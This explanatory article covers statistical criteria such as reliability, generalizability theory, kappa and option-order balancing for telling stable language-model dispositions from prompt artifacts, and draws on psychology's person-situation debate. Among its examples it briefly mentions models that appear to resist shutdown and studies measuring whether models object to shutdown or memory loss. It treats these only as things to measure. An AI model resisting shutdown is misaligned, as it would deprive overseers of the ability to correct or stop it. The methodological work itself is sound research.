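# Statistical criteria for treating a measured language model tendency as a stable disposition

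## What separates a stable disposition from a measured tendency?

Researchers describe large language models much as psychologists describe people. They call one model risk-averse and another agreeable, and report that some appear to resist shutdown. The evidence is nearly always a set of answers to prompts, and those answers can change when a researcher reorders the options or rewords the question. Deciding whether a result reflects the model or mostly the way someone asked the question is a statistical problem. Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for over a century, and most of the tests now used on language models come from psychology.

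Suppose a researcher offers a model 100 choices, each between a sure payment and a gamble. The sure payment always comes first, as option A, and the model takes it 70 times. When the researcher swaps the options and changes nothing else, the model takes the sure payment 46 times. The model looks cautious in the first ordering but leans slightly toward gambling in the second.

Each figure describes a *tendency*, which is the behavior a measurement shows, without any claim about its cause. A *disposition* is a tendency that belongs to the model and so recurs when the way of measuring it changes. The two figures average 58. One simple reading is that the model mildly prefers the sure payment and also favors whichever option comes first, which adds 12 points when the sure payment is first and subtracts 12 when it is second. A rewording could also shift the average, so 58 may not be the disposition.

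The two orders are two *formats*. A format is one way of posing the same question or choice, including its wording, option order, labels, response scale and type of task. Running the identical prompt again gives a *replicate*. Format, replicate and the particular set of 100 gambles are all *facets*, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different. The *object of measurement* is the thing whose differences the researcher wants to capture, and the same data can be used to study more than one object. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by a language model, takes the system under test as its object. Earlier work took the test item as the object in order to study annotation quality. The differences between items that such work measures are unwanted variation when the aim is to compare systems.

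Real models behave like the one in the example. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, posed a dilemma between two values 20 times in each option order. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, answered B every time in both orders, which meant it chose one value in the first order and the other value in the second. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same value in 93 percent of its answers.

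The effect of option order on a measured tendency varies a great deal between models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, estimated the guaranteed amount that a model values the same as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. For Claude Opus 5, that amount had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens over repeats of one prompt, and swapping the options moved it by 0.950 tokens. A standard deviation and a gap between two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the second is about three times the first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, swapping the options did not change the estimate. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is the more stable model, but this must be a slip, because their figures are spreads and a larger spread means less stability.

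### True score and error

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that the procedure would give over endless repetitions, and the error is whatever made this occasion differ from that average. If error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add, and *reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences in the object of measurement:

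reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the researcher tests many models whose true rates of choosing the sure payment have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points), and the error has a variance of 25. Reliability is then 100/125, or 0.80. A reliable measurement can still be inaccurate. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

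The trouble lies in the word "repetitions". If the researcher only ever repeats the identical prompt, the average over endless repetitions is 70, pull toward A included, and the pull counts as part of the true score. To see it as error one has to write it separately:

X = T + F + R

Here T is the model's average over all acceptable formats, F is what this format adds or subtracts for this model, and R is the random variation in a particular run. Averaging over n replicates divides the variance of R by n but does not change F.

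Temperature zero is the extreme case. Temperature controls how much randomness enters when a model picks its next word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word, so R nearly disappears. The researcher could run the 100 choices a thousand times, get 70 on each run, and report a measurement free of error, but swapping the options would still produce 46. F is the same in every run of the same prompt, so agreement between runs provides no information about F. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that models respond differently to different prompt formats even at temperature zero.

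A one-format study can therefore badly overstate its reliability. If F varies from model to model with a variance of 100 and the other numbers above stay the same, a researcher who uses a single format sees a variance of 200 between models (true differences plus format effects) and a run-to-run error variance of 25, and computes a reliability of 200/225, or 0.89. For conclusions meant to hold in other formats, the reliability is 100/225, or 0.44.

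*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes trait scores averaged over 30 runs. For the seven models that expose their word probabilities, those averages almost perfectly matched the scores computed directly from the probabilities (a mean correlation of 0.999), so 30 runs had removed nearly all the sampling noise. But when the same models answered direct rating items and short scenarios meant to capture the same traits, the two sets of scores had a mean correlation across models of −0.067, and more runs would not have brought them into agreement.

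Replicates are still worth having. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that a design with one run per cell cannot distinguish a system's particular reaction to one item and one judge from noise.

Charles Spearman's work of 1910 is the usual source for split-half reliability. This method correlates the scores on two halves of a test, then corrects the correlation r for the shorter length with 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 between halves implies 0.75 for the whole test. Lee Cronbach's alpha, from 1951, compares the summed variances of the items with the variance of the total score. Because alpha depends only on that ratio, it can stay high even when answers are missing from part of the scale. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports that answers a language model generated in place of human respondents had an alpha near 0.94, within 0.02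 of the human value, although almost none fell at the low end of the scale. In 1972 Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, which splits the single error term into one part for each facet.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"This model is risk-averse" can mean several things. Suppose the researcher runs two more models through both orders and records how often each takes the sure payment.

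| | Sure payment first | Sure payment second |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 46% |
| Model B | 60% | 36% |
| Model C | 50% | 54% |

A claim about level is that a model has a tendency to a certain degree, for instance that model A takes the sure payment more than half the time. The table refutes the claim about model A, or at least fails to support it, because the answer depends on the order. For claims about level, every shift between formats counts as error, even one that affects all models equally.

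A comparison between models can hold even when the format affects each model's score. Model A is 10 points more cautious than model B in both option orders, because the pull toward the first option is the same in both models and cancels. Model A is not reliably more cautious than model C. A format effect distorts a comparison when it differs between models, and a researcher can only find that out by testing several models in several formats.

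A measured tendency need not be a stable disposition, as the scores that Won and colleagues recorded under different access conditions show. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model's choices become more lopsided. Through restricted client software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48. With reasoning switched on, they scored 0.63, 0.64 and 0.67 respectively. The models stayed in the same order even though their scores changed, but this is weak evidence of a stable ranking because the gaps with reasoning on are tiny and three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

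Some claims are also about how a model ranks its own tendencies, for example that it objects to shutdown more than to losing its memory between conversations. Testing them means measuring the model's profile over a set of outcomes. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) put 15 such outcomes to eight models through five formats, with five replicates each, and required a claim about a profile to hold across format and replicate before it counted as a claim about the model. Because the five formats yield scores in different units, Hung standardized the scores within each combination of model and format. This is sensible for profiles, but it removes each model's overall level, so the analysis cannot show whether one model objects to these outcomes more than another does.

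A profile can be stable without being specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models largely agreed on which academic subjects are hard, and only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation in their success rates was specific to an individual model. A model's ranking of its own strong and weak subjects may therefore stay much the same when measured again, even though the average of the other models would have predicted most of it.

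### Why someone has to measure the answer key

A developer who wants to know how a model will behave after release needs a rule for telling a stable disposition from an effect of the particular prompt. The rule matters even more when researchers use the measured tendency as *ground truth*, the correct answer against which they score something else. They usually do this to test self-knowledge, by comparing a model's description of its own behavior with the measured tendency.

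Researchers sometimes know in advance what tendency a model should have because they deliberately trained it in. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between lotteries; the models called themselves risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights on each option's attributes, and the models could report the weights with some accuracy. In both cases, the researchers would still want to check that the training worked.

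Nobody has such a key for a tendency that arose from ordinary training. The researcher has to establish it by measuring behavior, and errors in that measurement affect every score based on it. Suppose the model in the opening example states that it takes the sure payment about half the time. That self-report is off by 20 points when scored against the first format, 4 against the second, and 8 against the average. The model's self-knowledge could therefore be judged anywhere from poor to rather good on the same self-report.

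Blandfort and Pawar used keys of this kind. They measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pushback, then asked each model to predict its own rates. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The models may have lacked self-knowledge, or the key may have been too noisy for anyone to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how well a perfect predictor could have done.

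Training a model on a record of its own behavior to make the tendency deliberate may not solve the problem, because the training can change the behavior. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar tried something close to this, so the tuned model's self-descriptions partly described the model before tuning.

### What counts as a disposition

Most working definitions in this literature are behavioral. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses the psychologist's word "construct" for a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an inner state. Definitions differ on how widely the pattern must hold, and this choice largely determines what data a study must collect.

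A weak version appears in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, in which Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires to 22 models. They speak of stable behavioral tendencies when response patterns stay consistent "across generation settings". Testing this requires only three runs at each of several temperatures, all under one fixed prompt. The model in the opening example would pass with its 70 percent, because the stability test does not involve F.

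Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, hold that a profile that comes from a trait recurs across items, framings and tasks. To test for risk-taking under this definition, a researcher needs gambles in which the risky option is A and others in which it is B, so that a preference for risk and a habit of choosing one letter lead to different answers. The researcher also needs varied wording and more than one kind of task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model a propensity such as risk aversion as a position on a hidden scale. They estimate the position from one benchmark, then test whether it predicts behavior on a second set of tasks that they didn't use for the estimate.

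Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, define traits as tendencies that "recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another". The agents they study are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Testing for a trait under this definition requires repeated runs of each task, several tasks for each model, and several models. The requirement to recur across tasks is demanding. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Llama-405B, an open model from Meta, has a consistency score of 0.348 when it repeats a task and 0.071 across tasks.

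The second half of Zhao and colleagues' definition, which requires a trait to distinguish between models, is contentious. If every model on the market resisted shutdown to the same degree in every format, resistance to shutdown would not be a trait in their sense. It would still be a disposition in the sense of Meyer and colleagues, and a developer would want to know about it. The requirement suits comparisons between models, but it seems to be the wrong test for a claim about how strong a tendency is.

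## Which changes of format should a disposition survive?

No tendency survives every change in the way a researcher measures it. A model that usually prefers a sure payment will switch to the gamble if the sure payment falls to one cent, but this doesn't show that its caution was an artifact of the prompt. The researcher therefore has to decide which changes a tendency should survive before testing whether it does. This decision defines what generalizability theory calls the *universe of admissible observations*, all the observations that the researcher would accept as substitutes for one another. For a language model, defining this universe mostly means deciding which formats to accept.

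Every figure for agreement depends on the range of conditions the researcher wants to generalize to. Suppose a researcher measures caution in many models, and the variance in their scores totals 325. Differences between models that hold across all conditions contribute 100. Differences that appear only under a particular wording or option order contribute 20, those specific to one response method 60, those specific to one kind of situation 120, and random variation between runs 25. If the researcher only wants to generalize to new wordings, the method and the situation stay fixed, and the variance specific to them counts as true differences between models.

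| Changes the researcher admits | Variance that counts as true | Reliability of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and option order | 100 + 60 + 120 = 280 | 0.86 |
| Response method as well | 100 + 120 = 220 | 0.68 |
| Situation as well | 100 | 0.31 |

All three reliabilities describe the same scores, so a reliability of 0.86 means little until the researcher says which formats it covers.

### Neutral changes, changes of method, changes of situation

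A disposition should survive changes that give the model no reason to answer differently, such as reversing the options, labeling them 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or replacing a colon with a dash. If the model chooses a different option after such a change, the difference is error under any definition of a disposition. Models often fail even this test. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answered B in both option orders, which means it chose a different option each time.

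Paraphrases are usually meant to be neutral too, but a rewording can change the question. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the same pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were related. Some prompts emphasized support, while others emphasized contradiction or missing information. The models' judgments changed measurably with the prompt. Kim and colleagues chose these prompts to steer the models, but a researcher can do the same by accident. "Would you take the guaranteed $10?" and "Would you pass up the chance of $30?" can describe the same choice while drawing attention to different options. The researcher should decide before seeing the answers whether the two wordings count as the same question.

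A change of method measures the same trait through a different kind of response, for example a forced choice instead of a rating scale, or behavior in a task instead of either. The best-known number in trait psychology, the "personality coefficient", concerns this kind of change. Walter Mischel coined the phrase in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire score and almost any measure that was not a questionnaire (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Textbooks often apply the limit more widely. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* extends it to correlations between behavior in one situation and behavior in another, and puts it at 0.30 or at most 0.40. These are different claims, and anyone who uses 0.30 as a pass mark for language models should know which one it comes from.

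Such correlations have some predictive value. Funder notes that a correlation between 0.30 and 0.40 is enough to get 65 to 70 percent of yes-or-no predictions right, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

Language models also show large gaps between methods. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, scored open-weight models on 20 behavioral patterns twice, once from human questionnaires and once from the models' choices in written scenarios. The two scores differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases. The largest gap was for negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset, where models often scored as more impulsive on the questionnaires than in their choices.

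Part of this gap may come from the units. When a five-point scale is converted to percentages, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 75. If the same model picks the matching option in every scenario, it scores 100, so the gap is 25 points even though the two results hardly conflict. Also, a questionnaire that asks a model how impulsive it is measures the model's description of itself, so a disagreement with its choices could mean poor self-knowledge rather than an unstable disposition.

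A change of situation alters the model's role or what is at stake. A researcher might measure caution when a model picks a lottery for itself, when it advises a retired user on savings, when it spends a budget as an agent, or when the topic is health instead of money. The correct answer may differ between these situations, so it is much less obvious that a disposition should survive the change.

### The person-situation debate

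Early personality researchers assumed that people would keep roughly the same rank order on a trait from one situation to the next. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb tested this on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at the table. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) gives the average correlation across situations as about 0.14. Similar results followed for decades. In a 1968 book, Mischel argued that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places, and many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality.

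Seymour Epstein's reply, in 1979, was that one act on one occasion is a poor measure of a person, and that reliability climbs as a researcher averages over more occasions. The standard formula for this is the Spearman-Brown formula, of which the split-half correction is the case with k = 2. If single observations correlate at r, averages over k of them correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If every pair of situations correlated at Newcomb's figure of 0.14, the average over 21 situations would correlate at 0.77 with the average over another 21 of the same kind, so the boys would differ quite dependably in their overall level. But the same average would still predict any single situation poorly, correlating at only about 0.33 with behavior in a new one. A developer could likewise have an excellent estimate of a model's general caution and still not know how it will behave in the deployment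 the developer cares about.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, found that single reports from everyday life were rarely very consistent, while average levels tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that sounded at two random times a day, and each time they rated their feelings and noted what they were doing. The study compared work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel with typical situations. Over three weeks, the stability of average positive feeling was 0.79. It fell only to 0.76 after Diener and Larsen adjusted for how each student used the rating scale and for the wish to look good, so response habits explained little of it. These results come from self-reported feelings, which may be more consistent than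 behavior.

Mischel thought that some of the variation between situations, which averaging treats as noise, was the most characteristic thing about a person. He gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward those with power over him, while the other does the reverse. Their average scores don't capture this difference.

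Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call such patterns if-then profiles, in which a person does X in situation A and Y in situation B. Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded the child's behavior in five situations: being teased by a peer, approached in a friendly way by a peer, praised by an adult, warned by an adult, or punished by an adult with a time-out. The researchers standardized scores within each situation to remove its effect on children in general, since most children are more aggressive when teased, for example. They then split each child's record into two separate sets of occasions and correlated the child's five-situation profile in one set with that in the other.

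If the remaining variation were noise, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. For verbal aggression and compliance, the averages were about as high when the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, so the profiles reflected more than a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant treatment.

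Funder accepts that these patterns exist but doubts how much researchers can conclude from them. An if-then profile is harder to measure than a person's general level because it is what remains after the researcher removes that level. He cites work by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008) in which general levels had a stability of around 0.80 and if-then profiles about 0.30. It is also unclear how finely to divide situations. Someone can be dominant at work but not at home, or at home about money but not about dinner. A narrower description predicts better because it comes closer to restating the observation, but a tendency to dominate meetings doesn't explain why Mary dominates them.

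### Four registers

Liu and colleagues ran a study similar to the camp study on language models. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each offering a choice between two reasonable-sounding actions. In one, the model can sort six mixed-up bags of groceries or leave them packed and find things as needed. The scenarios covered 20 behavioral patterns, including organization, financial risk and sincerity, and four *registers*, or roles for the model. The model chose for itself in the first person, advised a user on everyday matters, recommended a strategy for a task, or carried out the task. That makes 40 scenarios for each combination of pattern and register. A model's score was the share of scenarios in which it chose the option at the high end of the pattern.

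Within a register, the results were very repeatable. When the researchers split the scenarios in half, a model's profile over the 20 patterns correlated at 0.933 between the halves, or 0.963 after correction for length. Between registers, correlations averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice registers were the most alike, at 0.89, and the first-person and task profiles correlated at 0.63. For a given model and pattern, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four registers averaged 23.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the profiles are reproducible tendencies whose expression depends on the model's role.

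Some of the 23.4 points must be noise, because each score rests on only 40 scenarios. If a model's true rate were 20 percent in all four registers, chance in the choice of scenarios would still produce a gap of about 13 points on average. Noise and real shifts do not simply add, so on the same assumptions a real gap of around 19 points would produce the observed 23.4. The correlations are stronger evidence of a real change. With a reliability of 0.963 in each register, two registers with identical true profiles would correlate at about 0.96, well above 0.76.

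The high correlations within registers may come largely from preferences that most models share, much as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study agreed on which academic subjects are hard. Mischel and Shoda removed what the children had in common before computing correlations, so their 0.47 and the 0.933 here measure different things. The same step would work on the register data. One could subtract the average over models from each score, split the scenarios into two sets, and check whether a model's own pattern of change between registers appears in both. The models here, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, also date from 2024, and newer ones may shift more or less.

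A second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that a single disposition underlies the different registers. Using only first-person scenarios, they found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated the reasoning behind the two kinds of choice. Pushing the activations one way or the other along this direction changed the rate of the targeted choice by 79.6 points in first-person scenarios and by 67.4 points when the model carried out tasks. The same direction therefore affects choices in every register, but this does not show that it produces the differences between models, or between registers, when the activations are left alone.

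### Propensities with an ideal band

A model can choose differently in two situations without any change in how cautious it is, because the situations may call for different amounts of caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build this into their measurement model. For a capability, more is never worse, and the chance of success rises with ability. For a propensity such as risk aversion, too much and too little can both cause failure. Each item therefore has an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success for a model at position θ is

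P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The constant A makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band. At each limit, P is about 0.5. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also increase a when the band is narrow. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the standard one for a capability.

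One of their illustrations offers $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. The band of risk aversion for success on this item runs from −3 to 1, with higher values meaning more aversion. With their formula and a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 succeeds every time, a model at 1 about 54 percent of the time, and a model at 2 about 17 percent of the time. A researcher cannot tell from a failure on this item alone whether the model was reckless or too timid, and so needs items with different bands.

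In a second item, invented for this example, the model needs $10 for a bill due today, so the certain $10 is the right choice. The item's band runs from 0 to 4. A model at 0.5 succeeds on each item about 75 percent of the time, mostly gambling on the first and mostly taking the sure payment on the second. One unchanged position accounts for both results, though the model would look inconsistent to someone who only counted sure payments. On this view, a context-dependent tendency is stable if a single θ fits the situations once their demands are taken into account. Researchers can check this by estimating θ separately from two sets of situations. If the estimates are 0.5 when the model chooses for itself and 2 when it advises a user, and the difference is larger than the estimation error, the model's caution depends on its role as well as on what the tasks demand.

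Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that positions estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and that the predictions improved when they also took the models' capabilities into account. But they had pushed the models toward one end or the other of each propensity, and the smaller differences between ordinary models may be harder to recover. The bands came from GPT-4.1, which rated the items against written rubrics, so an error in a band becomes an error in θ. The method also needs items with a right answer, and it is unclear what the ideal band would be for a question about whether a model objects to being shut down.

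### How wide a claim has to be

Calling a model risk-averse without qualification gives people reason to expect caution in its next deployment, which will often be a situation nobody has tested. This is the best reason to require a disposition to hold across situations, and the definitions of Zhao and colleagues and of Meyer and colleagues require it to hold across tasks. Funder's objection to narrow traits also supports this requirement, because a tendency that holds only in the situation where the researcher found it explains very little.

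One argument for a narrower standard draws on Mischel, who sees no reason to expect a person to behave similarly in two situations unless they mean the same thing to that person. A good financial adviser follows the client's tolerance for risk, so a model that recommended to everyone the lottery it would pick for itself would be consistent but a bad adviser. A claim about one situation is also easy to test, and it can turn out to be false because the tendency still has to survive reordered options and reworded questions. A company that uses a model only to advise on savings needs to know how it behaves in that role and may not care how it picks lotteries.

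The two sides agree about neutral changes, and much of the rest of the dispute goes away if researchers specify the range of conditions their claim covers. Claiming that a model is "cautious when advising on savings" requires evidence from many wordings and several methods within that situation, while claiming that it is "cautious" also requires a broad sample of situations. An if-then claim, such as "cautious for others but bold for itself", requires the difference to recur in new scenarios, because otherwise a researcher could relabel every failure to generalize as a conditional disposition.

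The choice of universe can also reverse a conclusion about self-knowledge. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, so by that standard their self-descriptions were uninformative. But their if-then profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who described themselves as variable had almost none. The students seem to have been right about a regularity that the usual measure of consistency across situations misses.

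## Does the answer hold when options are reordered and questions reworded?

In the least demanding test of a disposition, a researcher asks one question in several versions that mean the same thing and counts how often the model's answers agree. Studies measure this agreement in different ways, and a set of answers that looks fairly stable on one measure can be no better than random on another.

### Measuring agreement on one item

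Suppose a model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble in ten variants of a question that differ in wording, labels and option order. It takes the sure payment in six and the gamble in four.

The *majority share* is the fraction of variants that produce the most common answer. If n(y) is the number of variants in which the model gives answer y, and N is the number of variants, then

majority share = max n(y) / N = 6/10 = 0.60

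The *pairwise agreement rate* is the share of variant pairs with matching answers. Ten variants make 45 pairs. The six sure-payment answers form 15 matching pairs and the four gamble answers form 6, so the rate is 21/45, or 0.47.

Neither figure allows for luck. A chance-corrected measure, which statisticians usually call kappa, does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

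Kappa is 1 when every answer matches and 0 when answers match only as often as chance would predict. With two options, random answers would match in half of all pairs, so here κ = (0.467 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.07, meaning the model's answers match slightly less often than coin tosses would. With five options, chance agreement would be only 0.20, so the same match rate would give a higher κ.

| Options | Times the model gave each answer | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | κ |
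|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Five | 6, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Five | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With two options, random answers have an average majority share of 0.62 over ten variants, so a share of 0.60 is no evidence of a preference. With five options, random answers average 0.38 over ten variants and reach 0.60 only about 3 percent of the time. For random answers with two options, the average majority share falls from 0.75 over two variants to 0.54 over a hundred, while expected pairwise agreement stays at 0.50. Pairwise agreement is therefore the better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of variants.

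A researcher also needs a rule for refusals. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of a popular political quiz. When the prompt didn't force a choice, even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of them. If a researcher drops such answers, a model that says "agree" to five variants of a question and refuses the other five gets a perfect consistency score.

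The table calculates chance agreement by assuming that a random answerer picks every option equally often. Across many items, a researcher can instead calculate it from the model's own answer frequencies. Suppose a model answers yes to 90 percent of questions, whatever they are about. Its answers to two unrelated questions would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. If its answers to a question and a paraphrase agree 88 percent of the time, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A model that splits evenly between yes and no would have a kappa of 0.76 at the same 88 percent agreement.

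In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and allowed only yes, no or neither as answers. All the models had high majority shares, about 0.90 for the best three. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 to 0.67 for those three but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These two models gave the same answer to 92.9 percent of prompts, as would be expected if both said yes to nearly everything. Alhetelah and Ahmad take the low kappas as a sign of greater sensitivity to wording. The low kappas could also mean that the two models gave so few answers other than yes that the questions hardly tested their consistency.

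Some of their paraphrases also slightly change the question's meaning. One question asks whether higher education should be free, and a paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. Someone could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

### Balancing option positions

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's choice may change when the options are reordered. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first, and label bias is a preference for a symbol, such as A.

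Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate preference for a letter from preference for a position in 20 models that are now old. When each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy also depended on which letter was correct, with a standard deviation across letters of 5.5 percentage points under the usual labels and 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, so that B might come first. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. The letters therefore caused most of the imbalance in that model, although some other models still had a clear position bias without letters.

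A researcher can balance both biases at once by moving the options through the slots. *Full permutation* uses every possible order, which takes n! prompts for n options, or 24 for four options and 120 for five. *Cyclic permutation* uses only the n rotations, for example 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Each option then appears exactly once in each position and under each letter. In both methods, the balanced score of an option is its average probability over the orders:

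balanced P(option) = average over orders of P(the label that carries the option in that order)

Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of n orders with the same balance gave similar results. Rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbors, so it does not balance any effect one option may have on the next.

Rating scales are harder to balance, because rotating one puts "strongly agree" next to "strongly disagree". Researchers usually reverse the scale instead. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes models that answered surveys while playing members of political groups. With both orders scored in the same direction from 0 to 1, a simulated liberal's average answer was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order. For a simulated conservative, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. Using each order for half the answers, as this study did, gives averages of about 0.37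 and 0.36. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the middle option in place, so it doesn't remove a bias toward the middle.

Averaging removes a bias exactly if the bias adds the same number of points in one order as it subtracts in the other. Zheng and colleagues assume instead that a model's pull toward a label multiplies its preference for the content. Suppose the content alone would give the sure payment a probability of 0.60, and the pull toward A over B is 0.80 to 0.20. With the sure payment as A, its probability is

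(0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.86

The probability of choosing the sure payment is 0.86 when it is listed as A and 0.27 when it is listed as B. The average is 0.565, closer to an even split than the true 0.60. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability recovers 0.60. The two methods give similar results when the position bias is small. For the 70 and 46 percent in the opening example, the ordinary average is 58 percent and the log-odds version is 58.5 percent.

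### A balanced score without a preference

Claude Opus 4.8 always answered B on the dilemma described earlier, so balancing the option order makes its answers split evenly between the two values. A model that weighed the values carefully and found them equal would also split evenly. Balancing removes the bias from the score, but only the second model was responding to the values.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey and recorded the probability of each answer. With the options in their standard order, the models seemed to differ a great deal. When the results were averaged over random orders, models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models departed more from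 an even split, but even GPT-4 was closer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The survey asks about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, so it is not surprising that a language model has no settled answer. But a researcher who used only one order could have reported that a model represents mostly women, and could have reported the opposite if the options had been reversed.

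A balanced score doesn't show how many individual choices were stable, even when it is not an even split, so the choices must be compared item by item. In the opening example, the model took the sure payment 70 times when it came first and 46 times when it came second. It may have taken the sure payment in both orders on 46 gambles, only when it came first on 24, and never on 30. Its choices would then agree across orders on 76 of the 100 gambles. But the same totals could come from 16 gambles where it took the sure payment in both orders, 54 where it took it only when it came first, and 30 where it took it only when it came second. Its choices would then agree on only 16 gambles.

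*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model whose answers never depend on the order has no positional bias, but a model with no overall positional bias may still change its answers when the order changes. If the model had taken the sure payment 58 times in each order, the totals would show no bias, yet it could have switched on as many as 84 items.

### Order, labels and wording

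*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of prompt change in one design. It tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature zero, using three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets about opinions or values. For each kind of change, it measured the share of variants on which a model gave its most common answer.

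| Change | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

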